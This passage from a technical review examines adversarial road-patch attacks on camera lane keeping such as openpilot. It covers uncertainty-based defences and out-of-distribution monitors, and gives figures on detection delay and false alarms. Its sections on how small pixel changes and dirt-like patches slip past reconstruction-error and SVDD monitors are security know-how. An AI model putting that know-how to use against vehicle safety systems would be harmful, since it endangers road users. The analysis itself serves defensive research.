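Braking does little in the first second. Chen and colleagues give openpilot's deceleration limit as 3.5 m/s². At that rate, a car that starts braking half a second before it reaches the patch slows from 20 to 18.25 m/s by then, which lowers its sideways acceleration by about 17% at the same steering angle. Braking could matter much more over a long patch. Without a minimum speed, the car would stop after 57 m, well before the end of a 96 m patch.

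### Errors in the printed algorithms

Jiao and colleagues write that the car follows the uncertainty-based path when confidence is low. The first of their two printed algorithms does the opposite. If C is below the threshold, it returns openpilot's original path, and otherwise it computes the new one. Software written this way would change the steering in ordinary traffic and leave it alone during an attack. The explanation in the text leaves little doubt that the comparison sign is reversed.

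The speed rule in the second algorithm also had an error in a preprint of the paper, where Jiao and colleagues wrote a minimum instead of a maximum. With v_min at 10 m/s, a car at 20 m/s would immediately get a target of 10 m/s. Once the car was slower than that, the target would keep falling until the car stopped. The published version uses the maximum, which lowers the speed step by step, but not below v_min.

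The two versions also differ in when the car brakes. In the preprint, the defence takes only the lane lines from the memory, and the car brakes at the first low-confidence frame. In the published version, the defence also replaces the current confidence with the stored value, so the car brakes only when all seven frames have confidence below the threshold, 0.3 seconds after the first low-confidence frame.

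That delay could be useful, because a single bad frame would not cause an emergency stop. With the comparison sign corrected, the published version would steer normally along stored lines during a brief disturbance and use the cautious path and the brakes only for longer ones. The paper does not discuss this difference, so it may be an accident of notation, and it is unclear which version produced the results.

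### Results on a recording and in a simulator

Jiao and colleagues first used a recorded drive along a straight four-lane highway at 20 m/s. They altered the frames to match the attacked car's position, as Sato and colleagues had done. With the original openpilot, the patch moved the car more than 1.5 m sideways. The defence reduced the maximum deviation by 66.8%, to roughly half a metre, which is small enough to keep the car in a highway lane. The defence worked better with its memory of recent frames than with the other parts alone. Without a patch, both systems kept the car in the centre.

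The second test took place in the LGSVL simulator, where the software controlled both steering and speed. The patch began 40, 80 or 120 m along the road, and its pattern covered between 25% and 100% of its pixels. The car deviated by 0.8 to 1.2 m with the original openpilot and by 0.1 to 0.4 m with the defence. The table shows the reduction for each setting.

| Share of pixels changed | Patch at 40 m | Patch at 80 m | Patch at 120 m |
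|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59% | 67% | 76% |
| 75% | 66% | 91% | 82% |
| 50% | 55% | 77% | 72% |
| 25% | 61% | 66% | 66% |

The average reduction is 70%, and only two of the twelve results are above 80%. The defence was least effective with the nearest patch in every row, but its effectiveness shows no clear trend with the share of pixels. The paper reports one figure for each setting and no repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

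Whether a car that deviates by 0.4 m stays in its lane depends on the lane's width. In a 3.6 m highway lane, a RAV4 would still be about a third of a metre from the line. In a 2.7 m local-road lane, it would cross the line, which it reaches after deviating by 0.285 m.

### How much did braking contribute?

The simulator test combined the new path, the memory, the new controller and the brakes. Jiao and colleagues did not switch them off one at a time, so the test does not show how much each contributed. The speed in the recorded drive was fixed, so the 66.8% reduction in that test came entirely from changes to the steering. That is close to the 70% average in the simulator, which suggests that braking was not the main cause of the reduction there. This comparison is not conclusive, because the two tests differ in many other ways and a single recorded drive is a small sample.

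Other simulations suggest braking can sometimes help against steering errors. When Chen and colleagues corrupted the path that openpilot 0.9.7 computed, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in every run. Automatic emergency braking alone prevented about 41% of these accidents, although it is meant to prevent crashes into the vehicle ahead.

This happened because every scenario had a slower vehicle in front. The attacked car drove up behind it, and the emergency brake stopped the car before it left the lane. On an empty road, that brake would not have engaged. A brake triggered by low confidence does not need a vehicle ahead, so it could help in cases that ordinary emergency braking misses.

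### What the tests left out

The most important missing figure is the false alarm rate. openpilot processes 72,000 frames an hour, so if confidence fell below the threshold in one frame in 10,000, a system that braked each time would brake about seven times an hour. Sudden braking on a highway can cause a rear-end collision, so this defence needs far fewer false alarms than a warning light does. One undisturbed drive on a straight road with clear markings is not enough to estimate the rate.

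The tests also included no bends, where several parts of the defence are harder to get right. Distant lane points are less certain on a bend, and the inside and outside lines may differ in uncertainty, which would expose the fault in the weights. On a straight road, the car only has to keep going straight, so almost anything that makes it respond less to new lane lines will look like an improvement, but responding less on a bend could take the car off the road.

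The patches were optimised only to bend the path, not to defeat the defence. They lowered confidence as a side effect, and the defence depends on this because it uses the new path and the brakes only when confidence drops.

openpilot has also changed. It no longer steers by lane lines or uses MPC in the car, so the defence would need a new trigger, a new path and a new way to influence the steering.

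### Planning for several possible roads

Later researchers have found other ways to use uncertainty in planning and control, but they have tested them on ordinary errors rather than road patches. *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision* (Trisovic, Carron and Zeilinger, 2025) replaces the soft penalty near a lane line with a strict rule that a steering plan must keep the car on the road for several plausible versions of the road at once.

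Their software fits a smooth curve to the centreline that the camera detects. It then alters the curve at random up to 100 times, keeps the versions that stay within 10 cm of the original, and selects the most different of these. The controller then looks for one sequence of steering and speed commands that would keep the car within the edges of every selected road.

They tested this with simulated miniature cars on a track 50 cm wide. When the car planned with only the detected centreline, it strayed up to 22.6 cm from the true centre, close to the track's edge at 25 cm. When it planned with ten versions of the road, it strayed at most 17.6 cm. On another track, using five versions slowed the car by less than 2%. A small onboard computer took 15.8 milliseconds on average to plan for ten versions, and at most 24.2.

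The 10 cm limit is the weak point as a defence against attacks. Trisovic and colleagues set it just above the largest camera error in their simulations, 8.8 cm. If a patch shifted the detected centreline by more than 10 cm, the real road would not be among the versions the controller considers.

Raising the limit does not solve the problem. On one track, raising it from 10 cm to 20 cm increased the maximum deviation from 19.0 cm to 22.4 cm, because the controller had to plan for such different roads that its plans became worse. A car in a real highway lane faces the same trade-off, since it has only 0.735 m to spare on each side and cannot allow for every error that an attacker might cause.

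Measuring uncertainty helps little if the controller ignores it. In *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles*, Lee (2026) measures the uncertainty of a lane network in simulated scenes outside its training data. The controller is designed to remove any lasting distance between the car and the lane centre that the camera detects. This improves cornering when the detected centre is right, but if an attack shifted that centre by 0.40 m, the controller would steadily steer the car to the wrong position.

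### Uncertainty in planners that choose a trajectory

Many newer systems compare several possible trajectories instead of steering between two lines. *UncAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds uncertainty estimates to two such planners, VAD and SparseDrive. The network estimates the position of each point along the road edges and lane dividers and how uncertain that position is, so each point becomes an ellipse. The planner uses these estimates to propose trajectories, then gives a score of zero to any that come too close to an uncertain road edge.

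On recorded drives, this reduced the share of VAD's planned positions outside the drivable area from 1.39% to 0.80%, and its collision rate from 0.23% to 0.17%. For SparseDrive, the share fell from 1.06% to 0.88% and the collision rate from 0.10% to 0.07%. No car followed the planned trajectories, so the study does not show how errors would build up over time. The method increases the network's size by only 1.9%, far less than adding a second or third copy of the network would.

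In *SUPER-AD*, Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025) go further and estimate data uncertainty for every pixel of an overhead map of the road. They call current planners "uncertainty-blind" because these planners treat everything the network detects as correct.

Both methods fit current driving networks better than a defence based on two lane lines does. But their uncertainty estimates come from the same camera images as the planned trajectory, so an altered image could corrupt the estimates along with the trajectory, much as Bouzidi and colleagues' attack corrupted the planners' safety predictions.

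### Slowing down by degrees

A car can slow down in proportion to the uncertainty instead of braking only when the uncertainty crosses a threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) describes software that does this for a driverless racing car. A network uses the traffic cones ahead to sort the next stretch of track into seven classes, from a hard left to a hard right turn. If several classes seem likely, the software lowers the requested speed until the car is close enough for a clearer classification.

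The researchers tested the network on 268 confusing images they had left out of the training data, such as tracks with fallen or randomly placed cones. Its uncertainty was clearly higher on these than on ordinary images. It chose the right class for 76% of the ordinary images, compared with 68% for a standard network.

A gradual rule makes false alarms less dangerous, since a small rise in uncertainty slows the car only slightly. But the rule would be too slow on its own against a patch that pushes a car out of its lane within a second.

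*Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) applies a similar idea to the distance from the vehicle ahead. Several networks estimate the distance, and a method called conformal prediction turns their estimates into an error range based on past errors. The controller takes this range into account when setting the acceleration. As with the 10 cm limit for miniature cars, a range based on ordinary errors may not contain the errors that an attacker causes.

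### Does a driving agent benefit from knowing?

All these systems follow hand-written rules for handling uncertainty. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, tested whether an agent could learn such rules by itself. In the CARLA simulator, the agent had to drive 150 m along a straight road behind other vehicles, and could only accelerate or brake. It learned by trial and error, with rewards for speed and for arriving, and a penalty for crashing or taking too long.

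Each agent's input was a simple overhead map of the road. To create errors, the researchers deleted vehicles from the map for short periods. One agent received no information about the deletions, while another received a perfect signal showing which vehicles were missing. This signal was more informative than any real uncertainty estimate could be.

The informed agent drove less cautiously. In tests with changing errors, it braked in 57% of its actions, compared with 70% for the uninformed agent, and kept an average distance of 29 m from the vehicle ahead, compared with 38 m. It closed the gap when the signal showed that the map was correct and fell back when vehicles were missing. The researchers conclude that the information helps the agent finish its task faster while still accounting for risks.

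In their own results, however, the informed agent completed fewer drives than the uninformed one in every situation. It reached the end in only 33% of the tests with changing errors, compared with 58% for the uninformed agent, and in 60% of those with a correct map, compared with 70%. Its shorter average driving time is therefore weak evidence of better driving, because a run also ends early when the car crashes.

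Grabowsky and colleagues compared only one selected agent for each condition, so another round of training might have produced a different result. Their agents also could not steer. Still, the experiment shows that even perfect information about errors does not automatically make driving safer. The uninformed agent had to be careful all the time, while the informed one could use the signal to drive faster whenever it seemed safe. A lane-keeping system that learned to use uncertainty this way would be most vulnerable to an attack that leaves its uncertainty estimate low.

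## Can a monitor recognise attacked images as unlike the training data?

Detectors of unfamiliar images have recognised some attacks in driving simulators. One flagged all 105 drives over misleading painted lines, and another flagged all 100 drives in which small pixel changes disturbed a braking system. However, none of these tests used a dirty road patch, and the test closest to lane keeping involved no attack. A well-chosen change to an image can also alter the steering even if it is too small for such a detector to flag.

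Most of these detectors examine only the camera image and do not use the driving network's uncertainty, so they could raise an alarm even when an attack makes the network confident and wrong.

### Rebuilding the image

SelfOracle, which predicted fewer failures than ensembles in Grewal and colleagues' tests, relies on an autoencoder, a network that learns to copy its input. The first half of the network, the encoder, compresses the image into a much shorter list of numbers. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the image from that list. Training on ordinary driving images reduces the rebuilding error

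e = (1/m) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is one of the image's m pixel values and x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value.

Because the list is so short, the autoencoder has to rely on what most training images have in common, such as grey asphalt and pale lines that meet near the horizon. It can rebuild a new picture of an ordinary road quite well. But it has not learned to encode unfamiliar objects, so it tends to blur or omit them, which raises the error.

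A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces each number in the list with a bell curve that has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The decoder receives a random value from each curve. Training also adds a penalty for every curve that differs from the standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This penalty keeps the encodings in one compact region, where nearby values decode to similar images. A detector can use either the reconstruction error or the penalty to measure how unlike the training data an image is. Repeated random draws also give several reconstructions of the same image, each with its own error.

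### Measuring the distance from a centre

An autoencoder learns to copy images, and it works as a detector only if it copies unfamiliar ones badly. Deep support vector data description (SVDD) trains a network specifically for detection. The network φ turns each image into a point, and training pulls the points of ordinary images towards a fixed centre c by minimising

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖W‖²

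The second sum keeps the network's weights W small, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The strangeness of a new image x is the squared distance between the network's output φ(x) and the centre c, ‖φ(x) − c‖².

A network that mapped every image to c would minimise the first sum but detect no attacks. Developers prevent this by leaving out the constant terms that would let the network output c regardless of the image. They also fix c before this training starts, at the network's average output for some training images.

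### From a score to a p-value

A rebuilding error of 0.01 means little by itself. Inductive conformal prediction compares it with the errors of ordinary images that the developers kept out of training, the calibration set. With n calibration images, the p-value of a new image is

p = (number of calibration images at least as strange + 1) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1000, or 0.005.

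The extra 1 stands for the new image itself. If that image comes from the same kind of driving as the calibration images, it is equally likely to take any place when all 1,000 are ranked by strangeness, so it has a 5 in 1,000 chance of being among the five strangest. An alarm at p ≤ 0.005 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 0.5%, whatever the quality of the score. This guarantee covers only false alarms, so a bad score would still miss most attacks.

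At 20 frames per second, a rate of 0.5% means a false alarm about every ten seconds. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) therefore combine many p-values before raising an alarm. They leave out the extra 1, which makes p equal to 4/999 in the example. This matters only when the new image is stranger than every calibration image, because p is then 0 and their formula for combining p-values gives an infinite result.

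### Combining the evidence

The formula is

M = ∫₀¹ Πᵢ a · pᵢ^(a−1) da

M works like the stake of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the p-values will be small. Small p-values increase the stake and large ones reduce it. The number a sets how boldly the gambler bets, and the integral averages over all values of a between 0 and 1. Ordinary images should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, in which case M is a martingale, meaning that it neither grows nor shrinks on average.

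Ten p-values of 0.5 give M ≈ 0.2, while ten of 0.005 give about 40 billion. Because M can be so large, the detectors use its natural logarithm, which is 24.4 in the second case.

For the VAE, Cai and Koutsoukos draw several rebuilt versions of each frame and compute M from their p-values. They then keep a running total over the frames:

S_t = max(0, S_t₋₁ + log M_t₋₁ − k)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The constant k makes the effect of a single strange frame fade. One reported setting uses ten versions, k = 6 and h = 156. If every version had a p-value of 0.005, S would grow by 18.4 per frame and pass the threshold after nine frames, or 0.45 seconds at 20 frames per second. That is about half the time a dirty road patch takes to steer a car to the lane line.

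SVDD gives only one score per frame. Its detector computes M from the p-values of the last few frames and raises an alarm when log M exceeds a threshold.

### What the guarantee assumes

The false alarm guarantee requires the new images and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Successive camera frames are not exchangeable, because they are nearly identical. If one frame contains an unusual road sign, the next almost certainly does too. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that M would keep growing over a long sequence even in ordinary driving. They use short windows and assume that the frames within each window differ mainly by random noise.

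The VAE version has a similar weakness, because Cai and Koutsoukos treat the rebuilt versions of a frame as independent evidence when all of them derive from the same picture. In one ordinary drive, the VAE could not rebuild a speed limit sign accurately, and the evidence for an anomaly rose until the car had passed the sign. The actual false alarm rate therefore depends on k and h, which Cai and Koutsoukos chose by trial and error.

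### What the simulator tests covered

Three studies led from Vanderbilt University tested such detectors in the CARLA simulator: Cai and Koutsoukos's paper, *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020), and *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021).

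| Study | Task | Change to the images | Missed | False alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and Koutsoukos, VAE | Braking | Heavier rain | 0 of 92 | 0 to 2 of 108 | 0.9 to 1.0 s |
| Cai and Koutsoukos, SVDD | Braking | Heavier rain | 0 of 92 | 0 to 2 of 108 | 0.6 to 1.0 s |
| Cai and Koutsoukos, both | Turning a corner | Painted lines | 0 of 105 | Not given | Not given |
| Cai and colleagues | Braking | Small pixel changes | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.05 to 0.45 s |
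| Ramakrishna and colleagues | Steering along a road | Rain, brightness, new road | No simple count | No simple count | 1.0 s |

In the rain test, a network estimated the distance to a stopped vehicle about 100 m ahead, and a controller braked the car from an initial speed of 90–100 km/h. The network and the detectors were trained on images with rain levels between 0 and 20 on CARLA's scale of 0 to 100. In one drive with heavier rain, the distance error grew to almost 11 m and the car hit the stopped vehicle.

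The delay starts when the rain level passes 20. The level rose by at most half a point per frame, so the detectors raised the alarm when the rain was only slightly heavier than in training. This shows good sensitivity to weather, but not how fast the detectors would respond to a patch that comes into view within a few frames.

The VAE detector was too slow when it rebuilt each frame 20 times. It needed 75 milliseconds per frame on a desktop computer with a graphics card, but a new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds. SVDD needed only about 2 milliseconds.

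The painted-line test is the closest to an attack on the road surface. A network computed the car's steering, acceleration and braking directly from the camera image. Cai and Koutsoukos painted two black lines on the road at a right-hand corner, positioned to mislead the network. The car crashed in 69 of the 105 drives, and the detectors raised an alarm in all 105.

A detector that raised an alarm on every road would have achieved the same result, and there is no count of false alarms at the corner without the lines. The detectors were trained on only 633 images in two kinds of weather, so they might also have flagged harmless new markings. Black lines stand out much more than stains that resemble dirt.

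### Comparing the image with the network's answer

An attack makes a network's output inconsistent with the image, so Cai and colleagues built a detector that takes the output into account. They combined the VAE and the distance-estimating network into one network whose two parts share their first layers. Training ties the encoding of an image to the distance of the vehicle in it, so images of a nearby vehicle have different encodings from images of a distant one.

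The researchers used FGSM, a one-step attack, to change every pixel value by 2% of the brightness range and push the estimated distance towards 100 m. In one drive, the estimate was wrong by almost 20 m and the car crashed. The attack also moved the image's encoding into the region for distant vehicles, so the decoder drew a distant vehicle where the camera image showed a near one. The large difference between the two images triggered the alarm.

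This result is promising for tiny pixel changes, but the attacker targeted only the distance estimate and did not try to keep the rebuilding error low. Cai and colleagues also did not run their earlier detector on the same attack, so the benefit of including the answer was not measured.

A detector for lane keeping could tie its encoding to the shape of the road. If a patch on a straight road made the network detect a left-hand bend, the decoder would draw a bend that isn't in the image, and the reconstruction error would rise. None of the three studies built such a detector.

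### The test closest to lane keeping

Ramakrishna and colleagues monitored DAVE-2, the steering network from Grewal and colleagues' tests, as it drove in CARLA. Their β-VAE multiplies the KL penalty by β, here 1.4. A larger β makes each number in the encoding more likely to respond to a different feature of the scene. The researchers picked the five of the encoding's 30 numbers that varied most with rain and brightness, and used the average KL penalty of those five as the strangeness score.

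The detector flagged heavy rain, strong brightness and an unfamiliar road with an F₁ score of 97%, a measure that weights missed cases and false alarms equally. One number in the encoding responded mainly to rain and another mainly to brightness, so the detector could also indicate the likely cause. On the unfamiliar road, it raised an alarm without attributing it to rain or brightness.

The average delay was 12.6 frames, or about one second at the test's 13 frames per second. The car was moving at only 0.5 m/s, so it covered about half a metre in that time. At openpilot's 20 frames per second, the same number of frames would take 0.63 seconds, which would leave little time before a dirty road patch took the car to the lane line.

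After an alarm, CARLA's autopilot took over, which used exact road data from the simulator. A real driver-assistance system has no equally reliable fallback, so even a prompt alarm would not by itself keep the car in its lane.

### Unfamiliar images with ordinary scores

The low error rates came from detectors trained and tested in the same simulator. In *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021) rebuilt Cai and Koutsoukos's VAE detector and an early version of the β-VAE. They trained each on either simulated or real driving and tested it on the other.

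The eight tests used AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar image higher than a random familiar one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Six of the tests gave results around or below 0.5, so the detectors often rated ordinary driving as stranger than rain or dangerous movements.

An autoencoder's reconstruction error depends on how complex an image is as well as how unfamiliar it is. The autoencoder may therefore reconstruct a plain, foggy scene easily even if it was never trained on foggy images. Feng and colleagues showed this most clearly with handwriting. A VAE trained on Japanese characters could not tell them from simpler handwritten digits, with an AUROC of 0.504. Raising the scores of simple images increased the AUROC to 0.939.

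One VAE developed for driving uses how things move between frames instead of what they look like. Its average AUROC fell only from 0.986 to 0.980 between datasets. However, such a detector would probably miss a dirty road patch, because the patch lies flat and moves through the image exactly like the surrounding road.

### A detector trained on known attacks

If developers have examples of attacks, they can train a network to recognise them. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, did this for three attacks on the cameras of self-driving software in CARLA:

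- Poltergeist uses sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture.
- SNAL changes pixels slightly so that the software detects objects that are not there.
- ESIA uses electromagnetic interference to produce coloured stripes.

The researchers simulated all three by altering the images. Continuous blur was the most damaging. It cut the driving score of Transfuser, one of the two driving programs, from 100 to 0.13 and raised its average distance from the lane centre from 0.23 m to 1.47 m. SNAL caused collisions but barely affected the car's position in its lane.

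The detector, AD², receives two successive frames from three cameras with overlapping views and reduces each image to 64 numbers. One transformer, a type of network that compares all its inputs with one another, checks whether the cameras' images are consistent. A second checks whether the scene changes plausibly between frames. AD² then labels the latest frame as clean or as one of the three attacks.

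AD² correctly labelled all 4,450 test samples, including 1,780 clean ones, from a route it had not been trained on. Zero false alarms in 1,780 clean samples is still statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%, or about two a minute at 20 frames per second. AD² takes only 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics card.

The perfect score applies only to the attacks in the training data. A dirty road patch is a real object, so it appears consistently in every camera that covers it and moves normally from frame to frame. The two consistency checks would have little to detect. Sahu and colleagues also assumed that attackers do not know about the detector.

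### Predicting danger instead of unfamiliarity

An unfamiliar image is not necessarily dangerous. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* with a simulated cart that balances a pole. When they changed the pole's mass, the resulting movements were unlike those the controller was trained on, but it still kept the pole upright on average. They therefore developed a monitor that predicts a vehicle's positions over the next five steps and how close it will come to an obstacle.

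The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted distance falls below the safe minimum plus an allowance for prediction errors. It adjusts the allowance as it goes, using

q_t₊₁ = q_t + γ (0.1 − e_t)

Here e_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.005. When an error exceeds the allowance, q falls and the allowance grows. This method, adaptive conformal prediction, does not require exchangeable data. It guarantees that, over T steps, the share of errors above the allowance is within 181/T of the 10% target.

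That guarantee is useful only over long periods. The guarantee needs 18,100 steps, or about 15 minutes at 20 steps per second, to bring the share within one percentage point of the target. For an attack lasting 18 frames, the limit exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

In simulation, the monitor predicted 94% of collisions for a small car that steered by laser distance measurements when 5 of its 21 laser beams were missing, compared with 48% for a simple prediction without an allowance. About 76% of the monitor's alarms were correct. For a simulated racing car among five other vehicles, it predicted 98% of collisions, but only 59% of its alarms were correct. These results relied on extra prediction networks trained on drives in the new conditions. A car might encounter a particular road patch only once, so such drives might not be available for training.

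A lane-keeping version of the monitor could predict the distance to the lane line. However, Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has error-free data on the vehicle's position and surroundings. If it took the line's position from the attacked camera, it might predict that the car would stay safely in a lane that did not exist.

### How a small change escapes these measures

Reconstruction error weights every pixel equally, but a steering network is much more sensitive to some patterns of change than to others. If FGSM raises or lowers each pixel value by 0.02, the mean squared change is 0.02², or 0.0004. Random noise of the same size gives the same figure but barely affects the steering, so the size of the change can't distinguish the attack from noise.

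Suppose that ordinary images have rebuilding errors between 0.004 and 0.012, depending on how much foliage and traffic they contain, and that the FGSM attack is applied to an image with an error of 0.006. Even if the autoencoder leaves all of the added pattern out of its copy, the error rises only to about 0.0064. Many calibration images have larger errors, so the p-value is not unusually low.

The same can happen with a dirty road patch. At Sato and colleagues' middle setting, the stains changed the brightness by 0.033 on average and by about 0.2 at most. Their mean squared change within the patch is therefore at most about 0.033 × 0.2 = 0.0066. If the patch fills a fifth of the image, it adds at most 0.0013 to the overall error, which is still well within the ordinary range. Measuring the error separately in each part of the image would make the patch stand out more, but also harmless stains.

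SVDD compares learned features instead of pixels, but its training doesn't make it respond to the features the steering network uses. A pattern can therefore change the steering network's output a lot while leaving the SVDD point close to the centre. Sahu and colleagues found a similar overlap with kernel PCA, a statistical method that describes ordinary images without learning from attacks. Blurred images were partly separate from clean ones, but images altered by SNAL or ESIA were thoroughly mixed with the clean ones.

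Cai and colleagues detected pixel changes of 0.02 because their decoder drew a vehicle at the wrong distance, which added far more to the reconstruction error than the pixel changes themselves. If a separate autoencoder runs beside a steering network, an attack designed for the steering network may leave the autoencoder's encoding almost unchanged and so not produce this larger error.

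## Can these monitors tell an attack from rain, shadows or worn paint?

These monitors cannot reliably tell the difference. Rain, shadows and reflections also disturb lane detection and raise uncertainty, and inconspicuous attacks imitate ordinary features of the road. At 20 frames per second, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of frames would raise 72 false alarms an hour. Waiting for several alarms in a row helps less than it would if errors in successive frames were independent, and even a half-second wait is too long once the car has started to veer.

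### Shadows and repairs that resemble lane lines

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LanEvil*, measured how much ordinary road features disturb lane detectors when there is no attacker. They built 14 kinds of disturbance in the CARLA simulator and sorted them into four groups:

- road damage, which covers cracks, repairs and tyre marks, and also guard rails
- pedestrians, bicycles and vehicles that hide the lines
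- shadows of streetlights, fences, railings and overhead wires
- reflections of the sun, of streetlights and from other vehicles

None of these 14 is worn paint, but some look much like attacks. Repairs can form long, straight patches, and sunlight through a railing can cast bright strips that resemble lane markings, much as the canopy does in the Negative Shadow attack.

The detectors were trained on 40,000 undisturbed images. The researchers then compared the detectors' accuracy on disturbed and undisturbed versions of the same scenes. The original study tested five detectors, and its successor, LanEvil++, added two newer ones (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, 2026). Accuracy is the share of lane points within 20 pixels of their true position. The F₁ score measures how well a detector finds whole lines, counting a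 line as found only if more than 85% of its points are correct.

The table shows the average losses of all seven detectors in percentage points. The last column comes from the 2024 study, which also tested one detector on 1,400 photographs of real roads.

| Disturbance | Accuracy, simulated | F₁ score, simulated | Accuracy, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | −2.6 | −3.9 | −7.5 |
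| Traffic hiding the lines | −3.0 | −7.2 | −8.6 |
| Shadows | −7.2 | −12.8 | −13.6 |
| Reflections | −6.9 | −13.4 | −12.8 |

These averages cover a wide range of severity. In LanEvil++, accuracy fell by 2.5 points at the mildest of five levels and by 19.1 points at the most severe. In real photographs, as in the simulator, shadows and reflections reduced accuracy much more than the other two groups did, and all the losses were larger than in the simulator.

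Training against attacks did not help with these disturbances. Training two detectors on images altered with PGD lowered their accuracy by another 1.45 points on average.

### When a tyre mark does the work of an attacker

Both studies also connected openpilot to the simulator and let it drive through eight of the scenes at up to 45 mph. They used the usual definition of a successful attack on a local road, which comes from Sato and colleagues and requires a deviation of more than 0.285 m within 2.5 seconds. In the scenes with road damage, openpilot met this criterion in 92% of frames, and in one scene tyre marks led it into a wall.

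Neither study's main text gives openpilot's figure for undisturbed roads, so part of the 92% may be due to the simulator. LanEvil++ does compare results with and without disturbances for LMDrive, a driving program that combines camera images with a language model. LMDrive met the criterion in 77.5% of cases with disturbances and 11.25% without.

The 2024 study also tested Baidu's Apollo software, which stops when it detects a lane line across its path. It stopped in six of eight scenes. Stopping is safer than hitting a wall, but a car that stops for a shadow on a busy road is also a hazard.

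In a physical test, a small robot steered by a lane detector completed 32 of 40 runs on a model road under normal conditions, but only 9 of 40 with added shadows or textured patches on the surface. The robot moved at 0.2 m/s and updated its steering twice a second, so the result is weak evidence of how a full-size car would perform.

### The same snow in two simulators

The same change to an image can be dangerous for one car and harmless for another. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) tested driver-assistance networks with 32 kinds of image changes. One network, a version of DAVE-2 that controlled both steering and speed, drove ten roads at five strengths of each change, in the Udacity simulator and in a simulator of the Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car. It completed every road in both simulators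 when the images were unchanged.

| Change to the image | Roads completed, Udacity | Roads completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 54% | 90% |
| Frosted glass | 70% | 94% |
| Black splatters | 58% | 66% |
| Brightness | 92% | 96% |
| Contrast | 90% | 52% |

The researchers attribute the higher number of failures in Udacity mainly to how each simulator models the car's movement. Because the failure rates differ, a monitor needs to do more than recognise snow. An alarm in every snowy run would have been right 70% of the time in Udacity but only 4% of the time in the Donkey Car simulator.

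Further training can make harmless conditions less disruptive. Lambertenghi and colleagues further trained the Udacity network on altered images and tested it in simulated weather it had not been trained on. The share of roads completed rose from 42% to 78% in rain, from 35% to 78% in snow and from 14% to 57% in fog, but the car steered less smoothly in most conditions.

The paper reports its largest improvement, from 5% to 85%, under a dark, overcast sky, but the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%. The table lists only seven failures in that condition, and the other percentages fit a total of 14 roads.

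### Alarms in ordinary conditions

These benchmarks measured driving and detection errors, not alarms. Other studies show that uncertainty also rises for harmless reasons. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which rain, reflections and dull light made the positions of road edges and lane markings less certain. In *Camera Agnostic Two-Head Network for Ego-Lane Inference* (2024), very high uncertainty about the car's lane occurred mainly at places such as intersections, where the image alone is not enough to identify the lane. It also varied when something blocked the camera's view, but rose little during an ordinary lane change.

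Worn paint would probably trigger the defence by Jiao and colleagues, which switches on when the combined confidence in the two lane lines is low. If wear reduced the confidence in each line to 0.25, the combined confidence would be 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.44. This is below a threshold of 0.5, so the car would brake as it would at an adversarial patch.

Grewal and colleagues found that the share of correct alarms in moderate rain, fog and snow varied widely between monitors. On average, it was 91% for an ensemble of five networks, 44% for SelfOracle, about 26% for Monte Carlo dropout and 12% for ThirdEye. However, the paper is inconsistent about what counts as a false alarm. The researchers say in the method section that they counted false alarms in normal sunny drives, but in the results section they say they measured the share of correct alarms in abnormal conditions. Only the second method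 would show how often rain causes a needless alarm.

Bad conditions can increase both false alarms and missed dangers. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested an alarm based on whether image noise changed a driving model's written explanation of its plan. As the noise went from mild to severe, the share of safe cases that triggered the alarm rose from 4.1% to 27.1%, while the share of unsafe cases it detected fell from 78.7% to 63.3%.

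Setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather can limit the misses, but it can also cause many false detections. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) set thresholds so that a network detecting road users would miss no more than 20% of them in any weather. This produced between 1.6 and 117 false detections per image, depending on the conditions. The same trade-off applies to lane monitors, although their task is different.

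### From single frames to alarms per hour

At 20 frames a second, a car processes 72,000 frames an hour. If the monitor wrongly flags a share p of them, the number of false alarms is

72,000 × p = 72,000 × 0.001 = 72 an hour

Requiring k flagged frames in a row would cut false alarms to about 72,000 × pᵏ per hour if frames were independent. That is one every 14 hours for k = 2 and one every 14,000 hours for k = 3.

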